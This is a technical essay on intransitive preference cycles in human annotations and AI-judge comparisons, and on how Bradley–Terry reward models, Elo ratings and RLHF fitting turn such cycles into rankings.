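Suppose answer A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C. Suppose also that when an annotator finds a pair too close to call, they pick whichever answer appears first. If B appears before A and C appears before B, the annotator chooses B over A and C over B. The gap between A and C is large enough to notice, so the annotator chooses A over C, which completes a cycle. Swapping the order in the two close pairs would remove the cycle.

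*Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes such effects with a formula for the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing the first answer divided by the chance of choosing the second:

log-odds = default + attention × difference in quality

The default covers the influence of order, format and eye-catching features on the choice. Attention measures how strongly a real difference in quality affects it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one option to another are the difference between their scores.

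Some biases fit a model that gives each answer a single score. If annotators like long answers, a long answer gets the same bonus in every comparison, which can put the wrong answer first but can't create a cycle. A bias can create a cycle only if its effect on an answer varies from pair to pair, as it does when annotators favour the first answer on the screen.

Uneven attention can weaken a preference but not reverse it, so without defaults it can't produce a majority cycle. It can still produce margins that no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits. Suppose annotators read B and C closely when comparing them but skim the other pairs. They might choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 88 per cent and A over C 60 per cent. Every majority is correct, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the first two rates imply that A would beat C 92 per cent of the time.

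Some evidence for these effects comes from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'. An extra second spent looking at one bar raised the log-odds of choosing it by about as much as a full step in the actual difference, though this may be partly because people look longer at a bar they already favour. Judging an angle is also simpler than judging an essay.

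### Telling the causes apart

Repeating the questions reduces random error. If each judgment is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 9 per cent of triples form cycles. Taking the majority of three judgments per pair lowers this to 2.7 per cent, and taking the majority of five lowers it to 0.8 per cent. Repetition doesn't remove a bias that recurs every time, such as a preference for the first answer shown, so a developer also needs to vary the order in which the answers appear.

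Averaging repeated choices can also create a cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and she chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre equally often. She always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, but she teaches in a different building on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her preferences are consistent on each day, but the weekly totals form a cycle, as they can when three voters with different rankings are combined.

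Regenwetter and colleagues use a test that allows for such changes. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together form a cycle. So if every choice comes from a consistent ranking, and the same mixture of rankings applies to all three pairs, the shares of choices that agree with the three statements can't add up to more than 2. The adviser's shares add up to exactly 2 and the 100 annotators' to 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.95, so both are within the limit. But if someone chose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time and C over A 30 per cent of the time, the total would be 2.1, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

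| Cause | If the same person judges the pairs again | Sum of the three shares |
|---|---|---|
| Random error, equal in all pairs | The cycle fades as repeats accumulate | At most 2, apart from sampling error |
| Majority of consistent people | Each person's choices remain consistent | At most 2, apart from sampling error |
| Different qualities in different pairs | The cycle returns | Up to 3 |
| Order on the screen | The cycle returns until the order changes | Up to 3 |

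A total above 2 can arise by chance when there are few judgments. It can also arise when different groups of people judge the three pairs, because the judgments then don't all come from the same mixture of rankings. Errors can cause it too, if they are much more common in one pair than in the other two.

A total below 2 doesn't show that a person's choices were consistent. Birnbaum gives an example in which one person compares three options in 100 rounds. The choices form a cycle in one direction in 66 rounds and the opposite cycle in the other 34. Each choice in the first cycle has a share of 0.66, so the three shares add up to 1.98 and the data pass the test, even though the choices were inconsistent in every round. Birnbaum therefore recommends recording all three choices from each round together instead of keeping only the totals for each pair.

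Preference data often lack the information needed for any of these tests. The votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, contain more cyclic structure than noise would explain. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* cautions that this could come from uneven attention or from pooling votes from different people and prompts.

### Do individuals really have cyclic preferences?

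Regenwetter and colleagues argue that many reported cycles in individuals' choices don't show cyclic preferences. Tversky had treated a cycle in one person's majority choices as evidence of an intransitive preference, but a person whose tastes shift from week to week can also produce one. An earlier reanalysis had also corrected an error in Tversky's statistics and found a significant cycle in the majority choices of only one of the eight participants.

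When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's data, six of the eight participants had totals above 2, but only one exceeded the limit by a statistically significant amount. The first participant's shares for one set of three gambles were 70, 60 and 85 per cent, which add up to 2.15. With 20 judgments per pair, sampling error could easily explain the excess. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 sets of results that pooled different people's choices. Four failed the test at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about five failures.

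They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students, without selecting those who seemed prone to cycles, and added two further sets of gambles. Each student compared every pair 20 times. Only two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same student, failed the test of whether a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced them. The test was reasonably sensitive, rejecting 77 per cent of the patterns in simulations that no such mixture could produce.

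Birnbaum replied that the test relies on the doubtful assumption that a person's repeated choices are independent. For 15 of the 18 students, choices made close together in time were more alike than choices made far apart, which suggests their preferences drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that Birnbaum's later tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and gave results that didn't replicate within the same participant.

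Birnbaum also pointed to a student who had passed the test but whose choices formed a loop of four gambles, with majorities of 80, 85, 90 and 80 per cent. The full loop appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. Birnbaum acknowledged that this could be chance, since there were several sets of four gambles where such a pattern could appear. The two sides disagreed less about whether people have cyclic preferences than about methods. Birnbaum thought the evidence for such preferences was weak, and cited an estimate that only 1 per cent of participants in one experiment truly had them. These few real cases might come from an illusion in which two slightly different probability wheels look the same.

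Later work gives more support to Tversky. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews his experiment and four replications. Earlier analyses of these data had compared how well rival models explain each person's choices. For about a quarter of participants, they found strong evidence against any mixture of consistent rankings. Ranyard and colleagues also tested two models that allow cycles. One that predicted majority cycles fit best for two thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions. But majority cycles can also arise from shifting tastes, so the earlier finding about a quarter of participants is more direct evidence of cyclic preferences.

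Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preference from noise. People tend to choose slowly when two options seem almost equally good, and those are the choices they are most likely to reverse. If cycles came from noise, most should contain at least one slow choice. In two existing datasets on gambles, 54 and 90 per cent of the cycles contained only fast choices. Using a fuller version of the method, which allows for shifting tastes as well as noise, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found that a substantial share of the cycles were genuine. The most common pattern was close to Tversky's rule. People accepted a series of small trade-offs between payoff and probability, then reversed them all in one large step.

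On balance, the evidence suggests that some people have cyclic preferences, but that most are consistent most of the time, even with gambles that researchers chose to provoke cycles. Chatbot answers differ in more ways than gambles, which vary in payoff and probability, so annotators have more opportunities to switch criteria. To find out how often they do, researchers would need the same person to judge all three pairs from a set of three answers more than once, with the order of the answers varied.

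## How often cycles are found in preference data

### What human data can show

Most human preference data can't be used to measure how often cycles occur. Many datasets hold only one pair of answers per prompt, which is too few for a cycle. Asking people to rank three answers doesn't help, because a ranked list can't contain a cycle, even if the person's separate pairwise choices would have formed one. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), for example, experts ranked three AI-written reports, and the researchers derived the three pairwise results from each ranking by assuming transitivity.

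*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, but most of its size doesn't help in finding cycles. Its largest source takes comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and treats one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later but still has a higher score. If comment A outscored B and B outscored C, then A outscored C, so these labels can't form a cycle even if the readers' preferences did. Jahan and colleagues measured cycles only for AI judges, as did the other recent studies of AI answers described below, so none of them gives a cycle rate for people.

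The closest human figure comes from a web search study, *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021). Online workers compared documents retrieved for the same query, and the researchers pooled their judgments of each pair. When workers had to pick a winner, 96 per cent of triples were transitive on average, so about 4 per cent were cycles. The transitive share ranged from 91 to 100 per cent across individual queries. The paper cites an earlier study in which at least 98 per cent of each judge's triples were transitive.

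Allowing ties made the judgments less consistent. When workers called A and B equal and B and C equal, they called A and C equal only 32 per cent of the time. This inconsistency, which is not a cycle, is what one would expect if small differences go unnoticed in two pairs and add up to a visible one in the third. The 4 per cent figure may be too low for annotators who compare AI answers, because relevance to a query is a narrower question than overall quality, and pooling several workers' judgments removes some of their errors.

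### How many cycles noise would produce

Repeated judgments offer an indirect estimate of how often cycles occur. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

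The last column below applies the noise formula from the previous section, in which the chance of a cycle is half the share of judgments that change.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Cycles expected from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 13% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 21% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 16% |

When all three preferences in a triple are slight, the rate of cycles comes close to the maximum of 25 per cent. Real triples often mix slight and strong preferences. Suppose A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and A is much better than C. The repeat rates imply an error rate of about 29 per cent for each slight preference and 15 per cent for the strong one, which gives a cycle 15 per cent of the time.

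These estimates are rough. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the overall repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 per cent, which corresponds to a cycle rate of 11 to 21 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a tie on the second occasion counted as a change. Some of the 24 changes may therefore have been ties, in which case the estimated cycle rates are too high for annotators who must pick a winner. The predictions couldn't be checked directly, because each question had only two answers to compare and a cycle needs at least three.

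The formula also treats inconsistency as random error, which may be wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotators have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. They examined two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would tend to cancel in an average, so a shift this large suggests that inconsistent annotators also lean in particular directions.

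### Comparing groups of different sizes

Some studies count cycles among three answers and others among four, and chance produces very different rates for the two. For three answers, coin tosses produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, as in a round robin of three equal players. Four answers have six pairs, so the judgments can turn out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Only 24 of these correspond to a ranking, because four answers can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The other 40 contain a cycle, or 62.5 per cent. For n answers, the chance level is

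1 − n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

where n! is the number of possible rankings. With five answers it is already 88 per cent.

A cycle rate of 8 per cent shows more consistency in groups of four answers than in groups of three. A group of four contains four triples, and if it has a cycle and no ties, one or two of those triples are cycles. The share of triples that are cycles is therefore a quarter to a half of the share of groups that contain one, so 8 per cent of groups means 2 to 4 per cent of triples.

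Researchers can count the cyclic triples in a larger group from each answer's number of wins alone, using a formula that Pokharel and colleagues take from classical statistics. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two. An answer with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up gives the number of transitive triples, and the rest are cycles. If four answers have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so two of the four triples are transitive and the other two are cycles.

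The share of triples that are cycles is the better figure for comparing groups of different sizes, because its expected value is the same for random groups of any size drawn from the same pool of answers. The expected value of Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, a common alternative, depends on group size. The coefficient equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. If 5 per cent of triples are cycles, it averages 0.95 for groups of three answers, 0.90 for groups of four and close to 0.80 for very large groups.

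### AI judges

AI judges are easier to study than people because researchers can ask them about every pair as often as they like. Jahan and colleagues tested three AI judges on long answers, asking about each pair three times and taking the majority verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used two versions of Llama 3 to judge answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also examined the HelpSteer2 dataset but give no cycle rate for it.

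Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the answers AI models gave to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a widely used test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the preferences used in training. They gave five judges groups of four answers and allowed ties.

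| Study | AI judge | Unit counted | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Testable triples | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4-Scout | Testable triples | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | Testable triples | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | Samples of three answers | 7.6% |
| | Llama-3-8B | Samples of three answers | 10.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Triples | 4.0–8.5% |
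| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Triples | 20.9–22.9% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Five judges, including GPT-5.2 | Groups of four | 5–9% |

Even the rates for three answers aren't fully comparable. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, since the third can't then complete a cycle. Excluding such triples raises the measured cycle rate and also raises the rate expected by chance above 25 per cent. Ties also affect the rates, because a tied pair can't be a link in a cycle. In the groups of four, the judges declared ties in about 8 per cent of pairs.

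Stronger judges usually produce fewer cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to chance, and the larger Llama 3 model produced fewer cycles than the smaller one. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found the same trend across 20 models, although those models were choosing tasks to perform, not judging answers.

Cycles can also be more common when the answers are similar in quality. Xu and colleagues tested four sets of three AI models. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed cycles for 4.0 per cent of instructions when one model was clearly better than the second and the second clearly better than the third, and for 8.5 per cent when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments didn't show this pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that it often couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and relied on the order in which they were shown.

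The study tested the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, over 96 per cent of instructions included at least one comparison whose winner changed with the order. Averaging both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17 to 44 per cent compared with picking an order at random. But some cycles remained even when every comparison had the same winner in both orders, so position can't explain them all.

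Giving the judge a checklist reduced cycles slightly. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to position but produced more cycles. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties also increased cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse when they compared four prompts for the judge Qwen3-32B. The prompt that led to the most cautious verdicts produced cycles in 2.3 per cent of groups, against 5.7 to 6.7 per cent for the others. It also had the lowest accuracy, at 77 per cent compared with 82 to 86 per cent.

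A low cycle rate is weak evidence that a judge is right. Jahan and colleagues' three judges agreed with human choices between 68 and 69 per cent of the time, although their cycle rates differed by a factor of three. The results for Qwen3-32B suggest that this is because a judge's errors can fit a consistent but mistaken ranking, as they would if it always favoured longer answers. With the most accurate prompt, 6.7 per cent of Qwen3-32B's groups contained a cycle. If errors were independent and equally likely in every pair, an error rate of only 2 to 3 per cent would produce that many. Yet when the judge chose between an answer known to be better and a worse one, it was wrong 14 per cent of the time, so most of its errors must have been consistent with one another.

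### Rankings that depend on the opponent

Undetected cycles can still distort a ranking. To save money, tests such as AlpacaEval compare every AI model with one fixed opponent, the baseline, and rank the models by how often they win, much like ranking a football league by each team's result against the same club. If the judge is transitive, the choice of baseline shouldn't affect the order much, but a cycle can make a model rank high against one baseline and low against another.

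Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, using each of the 20 as the baseline in turn. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61 per cent of models kept their place between any two rankings.

This happened even though there was no cycle among the models once Xu and colleagues averaged the judgments over all instructions. Whenever one model beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third. The cycles on individual instructions were too few and too varied to produce a cycle in the averages. But the margins didn't fit a single set of scores. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half their comparisons with the other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts the same 68 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual figure was 72 per cent. Small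 discrepancies like this can change the order of closely ranked models.

Xu and colleagues propose a round robin as a remedy. They compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to all the results. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. A full round robin needs 19 extra matchups to add a new model to a field of 19, but they found that a version of the Swiss system gave nearly the same ranking with about five.

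### One noisy ordering or several

Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as measurement error. In their account, each group of answers has a true ranking, and random fluctuations sometimes reverse a judgment. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest instead that an AI model may hold several orderings, each consistent, and use a different one from answer to answer. Its choices would then form cycles for the same reason that majority votes do.

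One study tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. In two tasks, which had correct answers, the models judged which of two US cities has more people or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier of two jokes or decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

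The first question was whether one ordering plus noise could explain the choices. A single ordering limits which combinations of win rates are possible among three options. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) distinguishes three conditions on how often a model should choose A over C if it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time.

| Condition | Share of choices for A over C |
|---|---|
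| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two shares |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two shares |

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong condition, because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. A cycle breaks even the weak condition, but choices can break the strong condition without forming a cycle, as in the earlier example of uneven attention, where annotators chose A over C less often than B over C.

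Chawla and colleagues tested the strong condition. They sorted the items by Borda score and, for every triple, calculated how far the first item's win rate against the third fell short of the larger of the first's win rate against the second and the second's against the third. They counted triples with no shortfall as zero and averaged over all triples. To see how large a shortfall noise could produce, they fitted a curve in which a pair's win rate depends only on the gap between the two Borda scores, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it.

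The actual shortfall was larger than noise would explain for nearly every combination of model and task, even when each wording and order was analyzed separately. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. Some of the violations were real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

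The test can miss cycles and doesn't measure how often they occur. Taken alone, the cycle among 100 annotators in the first section would score zero, because its Borda order is A, C, B, and A's 80 per cent against B exceeds both A's 45 per cent against C and C's 40 per cent against B.

The test also doesn't control for a possible bias towards certain letters. Chawla and colleagues labelled the items with random letters, but their published procedure draws the letters once for each pair and keeps them for every repetition. If a model tends to pick some letters over others, an item gets an advantage in some pairs and a disadvantage in others, which can create a cycle.

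The next step was to fit several orderings at once. In this model, each choice begins with a random draw of one ordering. The AI model then either tosses a coin or follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's scores:

P(A over B) = Σ wₖ × [cₖ/2 + (1 − cₖ) / (1 + exp(−(rₖA − rₖB)))]

Here wₖ is the probability of drawing ordering k, cₖ is the chance of a coin toss, and rₖA and rₖB are the scores of A and B in that ordering. Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings. To check the result, they hid all the choices for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden choices. In most cases, the model predicted at least as well with several orderings as with one. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

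But several orderings don't explain every violation. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put practically all the weight on one ordering, even though the test had found violations in those cases too. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had one of the largest excesses, at 7.7 points, but only one ordering. Where the fit did find several orderings, their number is uncertain. In trials with artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but struggled with five, and its estimates for some of the AI models were close to five. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors shared across comparisons could look like extra orderings, and that nothing outside the choices confirms that the orderings exist.

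The same model produced three orderings when fitted to human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare.

| Share of comparisons | Whom the ordering tends to protect |
|---|---|
| 59% | Children and pregnant women, over executives and criminals |
| 26% | Doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women |
| 15% | No clear pattern reported |

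This is evidence that a single average can hide opposing human values, but it doesn't measure how often human preferences form cycles. The published tests of the strong condition cover only the AI models. The votes also pool many people, so the 26 per cent could come from a distinct minority or from people who sometimes reason that way. These proportions don't make cycles likely. If the largest group followed its ordering without error, its 59 per cent would win every pairwise vote, and the majorities would form no cycle. A cycle could arise only among people the largest group finds hard to choose between.

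The two accounts of cycles conflict less than they appear to. Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that errors are independent, but accept that real judges may have cyclic preferences when answers excel in different ways, and that treating those cycles as noise could discard valid information. Chawla and colleagues found violations that persisted over many repetitions, so independent errors around one ordering explain them poorly.

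But a persistent pattern can be a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its fitted orderings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Triples that included Denver broke the strong condition 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent. Cities have a true order by population, so these orderings reflect confusion about Denver rather than different values. Jokes have no such order to check against, so several fitted orderings could mean that a model has several tastes or that it is confused in several ways.

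## What a Bradley–Terry reward model does with a cycle

Standard training doesn't check for cycles. When preferences are cyclic, the order of the fitted scores depends on the votes, but also on how often annotators compared each pair and which other answers were in the set, neither of which has anything to do with quality.

### Scores that respect every majority

A score respects a majority if the answer most people prefer scores higher. No score can respect every majority in a cycle, because each answer would have to score higher than itself.

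Conversely, if no pair ties and there is no cycle, a score that respects every majority exists. This is the theorem from Liu and colleagues mentioned in the first section, and its proof constructs such a score. Without ties or cycles, one answer must beat all the others, so it gets the highest score. The remaining answers contain no ties or cycles either, so one of them beats all the rest and gets the next highest score, and so on down to the last answer.

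If tied answers must have equal scores, ties can make preferences impossible to fit even without a cycle. For example, no set of scores fits if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C.

The theorem only guarantees that suitable scores exist. Training a Bradley–Terry model may not find them, because it minimises the average loss rather than counting how many majorities the scores match, and a different condition holds at the minimum.

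### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Take one answer and one comparison that the current scores give it a probability p of winning. If it wins, the loss is −log p, and raising its score slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − p. If it loses, raising its score increases the loss at a rate of p. Over all of its comparisons, the loss therefore falls at a rate of

(sum of 1 − p over wins) − (sum of p over losses) = observed wins − sum of p over all comparisons

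The last sum is the number of wins the scores predict. At the minimum, no small change in any score reduces the loss, so for every answer

observed wins = predicted wins

If one group of answers won every comparison with the rest, no finite scores meet this condition, and the gap between the two groups' scores keeps growing as training continues. Otherwise, if chains of comparisons connect all the answers, exactly one set of scores meets it, up to adding the same number to every score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces both the condition and the model back to Zermelo.

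When annotators compare every pair equally often, the condition means that the reward model ranks answers by their total votes, which is also the order of their Borda scores. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument line by line. Suppose the model scores A higher than B. The formula then gives A a better chance than B of beating any third answer, and a better than even chance of beating B. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and because each answer's predicted wins equal its observed wins, A also won more votes.

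In football terms, each vote is a goal. When every match has the same number of goals, ranking by total goals gives the same order as ranking by goal difference. Football uses goal difference only to separate teams with equal points, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model in effect ranks by goal difference alone.

The model can therefore rank a Condorcet winner below another answer even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example of uneven attention, A beats both B and C with 60 per cent of the vote, but B beats C with 88 per cent, so B has more votes in total, 128 to A's 120 per hundred comparisons of each pair. The fitted scores put B first and predict that A would beat B only 47 per cent of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses this case to show that a fit can reverse a ranking even when every majority is correct.

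Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score as a measure of broad acceptability. It favours an answer that does reasonably well against every alternative over one that some people love and others reject. Critics of the rule say this rewards blandness.

### Fitting the 100 annotators

In the first section's example of 100 annotators, A receives 125 votes in total, C receives 95 and B receives 80. Solving the fitting condition gives rewards of about 0.34 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.27 for B.

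| Pair | Share of votes | Share the rewards predict | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 65% | Kept |
| B over C | 60% | 45% | Reversed |
| C over A | 55% | 40% | Reversed |

The predicted totals match the observed ones. A's predicted 65 votes against B and 60 against C add up to 125, as do its actual 80 and 45. But in every pair, the winner's predicted share is about 15 points below its actual share. With three answers, the errors around the loop must be equal. If the prediction for A against B is 15 votes too low, the prediction for A against C must be 15 too high to keep A's total right. That makes C's prediction against A 15 too low, so its prediction against B must be 15 too high.

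The 15 points preserve A's large majority over B but reverse the other two majorities. The order A, B, C would have reversed only the narrow majority for C over A and contradicted fewer individual votes, 115 rather than 135. The fitted order puts C above B mainly because B lost so heavily to A.

The next stage of training can turn these modest differences into a near certainty. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula for the result of reinforcement learning if it reaches its optimum:

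new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / penalty weight)

The penalty weight sets how strongly training discourages drift from the original model. If the three answers start out equally likely and the weight is 0.1, the trained model gives answer A 98 per cent of the time, although 55 of the 100 annotators preferred C.

If the cycle is perfectly balanced, all three answers get the same reward. Suppose each answer beats the next with the same share p of the votes. It then gets p against one opponent and 1 − p against the other, so every total is 1, whether the majorities are 51 per cent or unanimous. The model predicts an even split for every pair, just as it would if annotators had no preference, and the formula above leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

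### Ties broken by accident

Comparing some pairs more often than others can break an exact tie in the rewards. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. The rewards are equal if they compare all pairs equally often. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, most of the extra comparisons are wins for A over B, and the rewards become about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B.

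A comes first only because of the extra comparisons, since nobody's preferences have changed. If annotators had compared B with C twice as often, B would have come first, and extra comparisons of C with A would have put C first. A round robin prevents this by making every pair meet equally often, but in preference data the frequencies depend on how the developer samples the answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, A's small lead would make the trained model give answer A 75 per cent of the time and answer B 5 per cent.

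Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove a general version of this result for Elo ratings. After each game, the Elo system changes a player's rating by

step size × (result − predicted chance of winning)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the same adjustment that reward-model training makes to a score after one comparison. Hamilton and colleagues show that, as long as the pairings connect all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero, even if the players' results are cyclic. But if no set of ratings fits every pair's win rate exactly, that point depends on how often each pair meets. More games reduce the noise in the ratings but don't remove this dependence.

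The proof uses the extreme case in which annotators never compare some pairs. If they never compare C with A in the two-thirds cycle, the model fits the two remaining results exactly by scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that A would beat C 80 per cent of the time, although C would win two thirds of those votes. If annotators left out a different pair, a different answer would rank first.

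Duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the set also contains a near-copy of C, which does as well as C against A and B and ties with C itself. Per comparison of each pair, the vote totals are now

- B: 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.67
- C and its copy: 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.5 each
- A: 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.33

B comes first with a reward of about 0.17, C and its copy get 0, and A comes last with −0.17. B gains because it beats both C and the copy, while A loses to both. A football league wouldn't let a club enter two identical teams, but language models often write several versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions may reflect only how the developer sampled and filtered the answers.

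*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the effect. Halpern and colleagues explain that the method must give a near-copy almost the same reward as the original and leave the other rewards almost unchanged when the copy is added. The method gives each answer a weight equal to the share of a space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. If C and its copy split the weight that C had alone, the rewards in the example return to a three-way tie. The developer still has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers, and with a poor measure, the method could treat different answers as copies.

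### One label per pair

The Borda result assumes that training uses the full split of votes on each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that in practice most pairs get only one label, because a second label for every pair would double the cost of annotation. With a single label, one answer gets the pair's whole vote. An answer's total votes then equal the number of opponents it beats, so the fitted order follows the Copeland score.

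One advantage over the Borda order is that a Condorcet winner always comes first, because no other answer can have as many wins as one that wins all its comparisons. If the labels form a consistent ranking of all the answers, the scores reproduce it.

Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who do collect several labels for each pair replace them with one label for the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already do this, treating the size of the majority as noise. In the election example from the first section, fitting the model to the full votes would rank the Condorcet winner second, while fitting it to the majority labels would rank her first.

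The method discards the margins of the 100 annotators' votes. Only A over B, B over C and C over A remain, so all three rewards are equal and the 80–20 vote counts the same as the 55–45 vote. A pure cycle stays tied under Copeland scores however lopsided its majorities are, and the method has no way to break the tie.

When each pair has only one label, the guarantee also depends on whom the developer happened to ask. The theorem concerns majorities among the collected labels, and a majority of one may not match the majority of the population. Suppose a different random person labels each pair in the four-answer example from Liu and colleagues. The chance that the Condorcet winner wins all three of its labels is the product of its shares of the vote:

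0.53 × 0.52 × 0.51 = 14 per cent

The proof also needs a label for every pair. Suppose there are four answers, A to D, and people would always prefer the one with the earlier letter. The developer collects only three labels: A over D, B over C and C over D. All three are correct, but none of them shows whether A is better than B. Training often includes a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite. With such a penalty, A, the Condorcet winner, always comes second to B, because B beat C, which beat D, while A beat only D.

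Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of having annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons and covers every pair. But if one person ranks all the responses, the fitted scores reproduce that person's order.

### The ranking part and the circulating part

Mathematicians have a way to separate the information that scores can express from the information they can't. It starts from the log-odds of each result, which the Bradley–Terry model treats as the difference between two scores. Around any loop these differences cancel:

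(rA − rB) + (rB − rC) + (rC − rA) = 0

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* also states the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of scores fits all the results exactly.

For the 100 annotators, the sum is about 2. It is also about 2 in the example of uneven attention, so a non-zero sum doesn't require a majority cycle.

When the log-odds around a loop don't sum to zero, they can still be split into a ranking part, which is a set of score differences, and a circulating part, which runs around loops and favours no answer overall. This split, called the Hodge decomposition, is unique for given comparison frequencies. With three answers compared equally often, the circulating part of each comparison is the average of the log-odds around the loop.

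| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.26 | 0.66 |
| C over A | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.66 |

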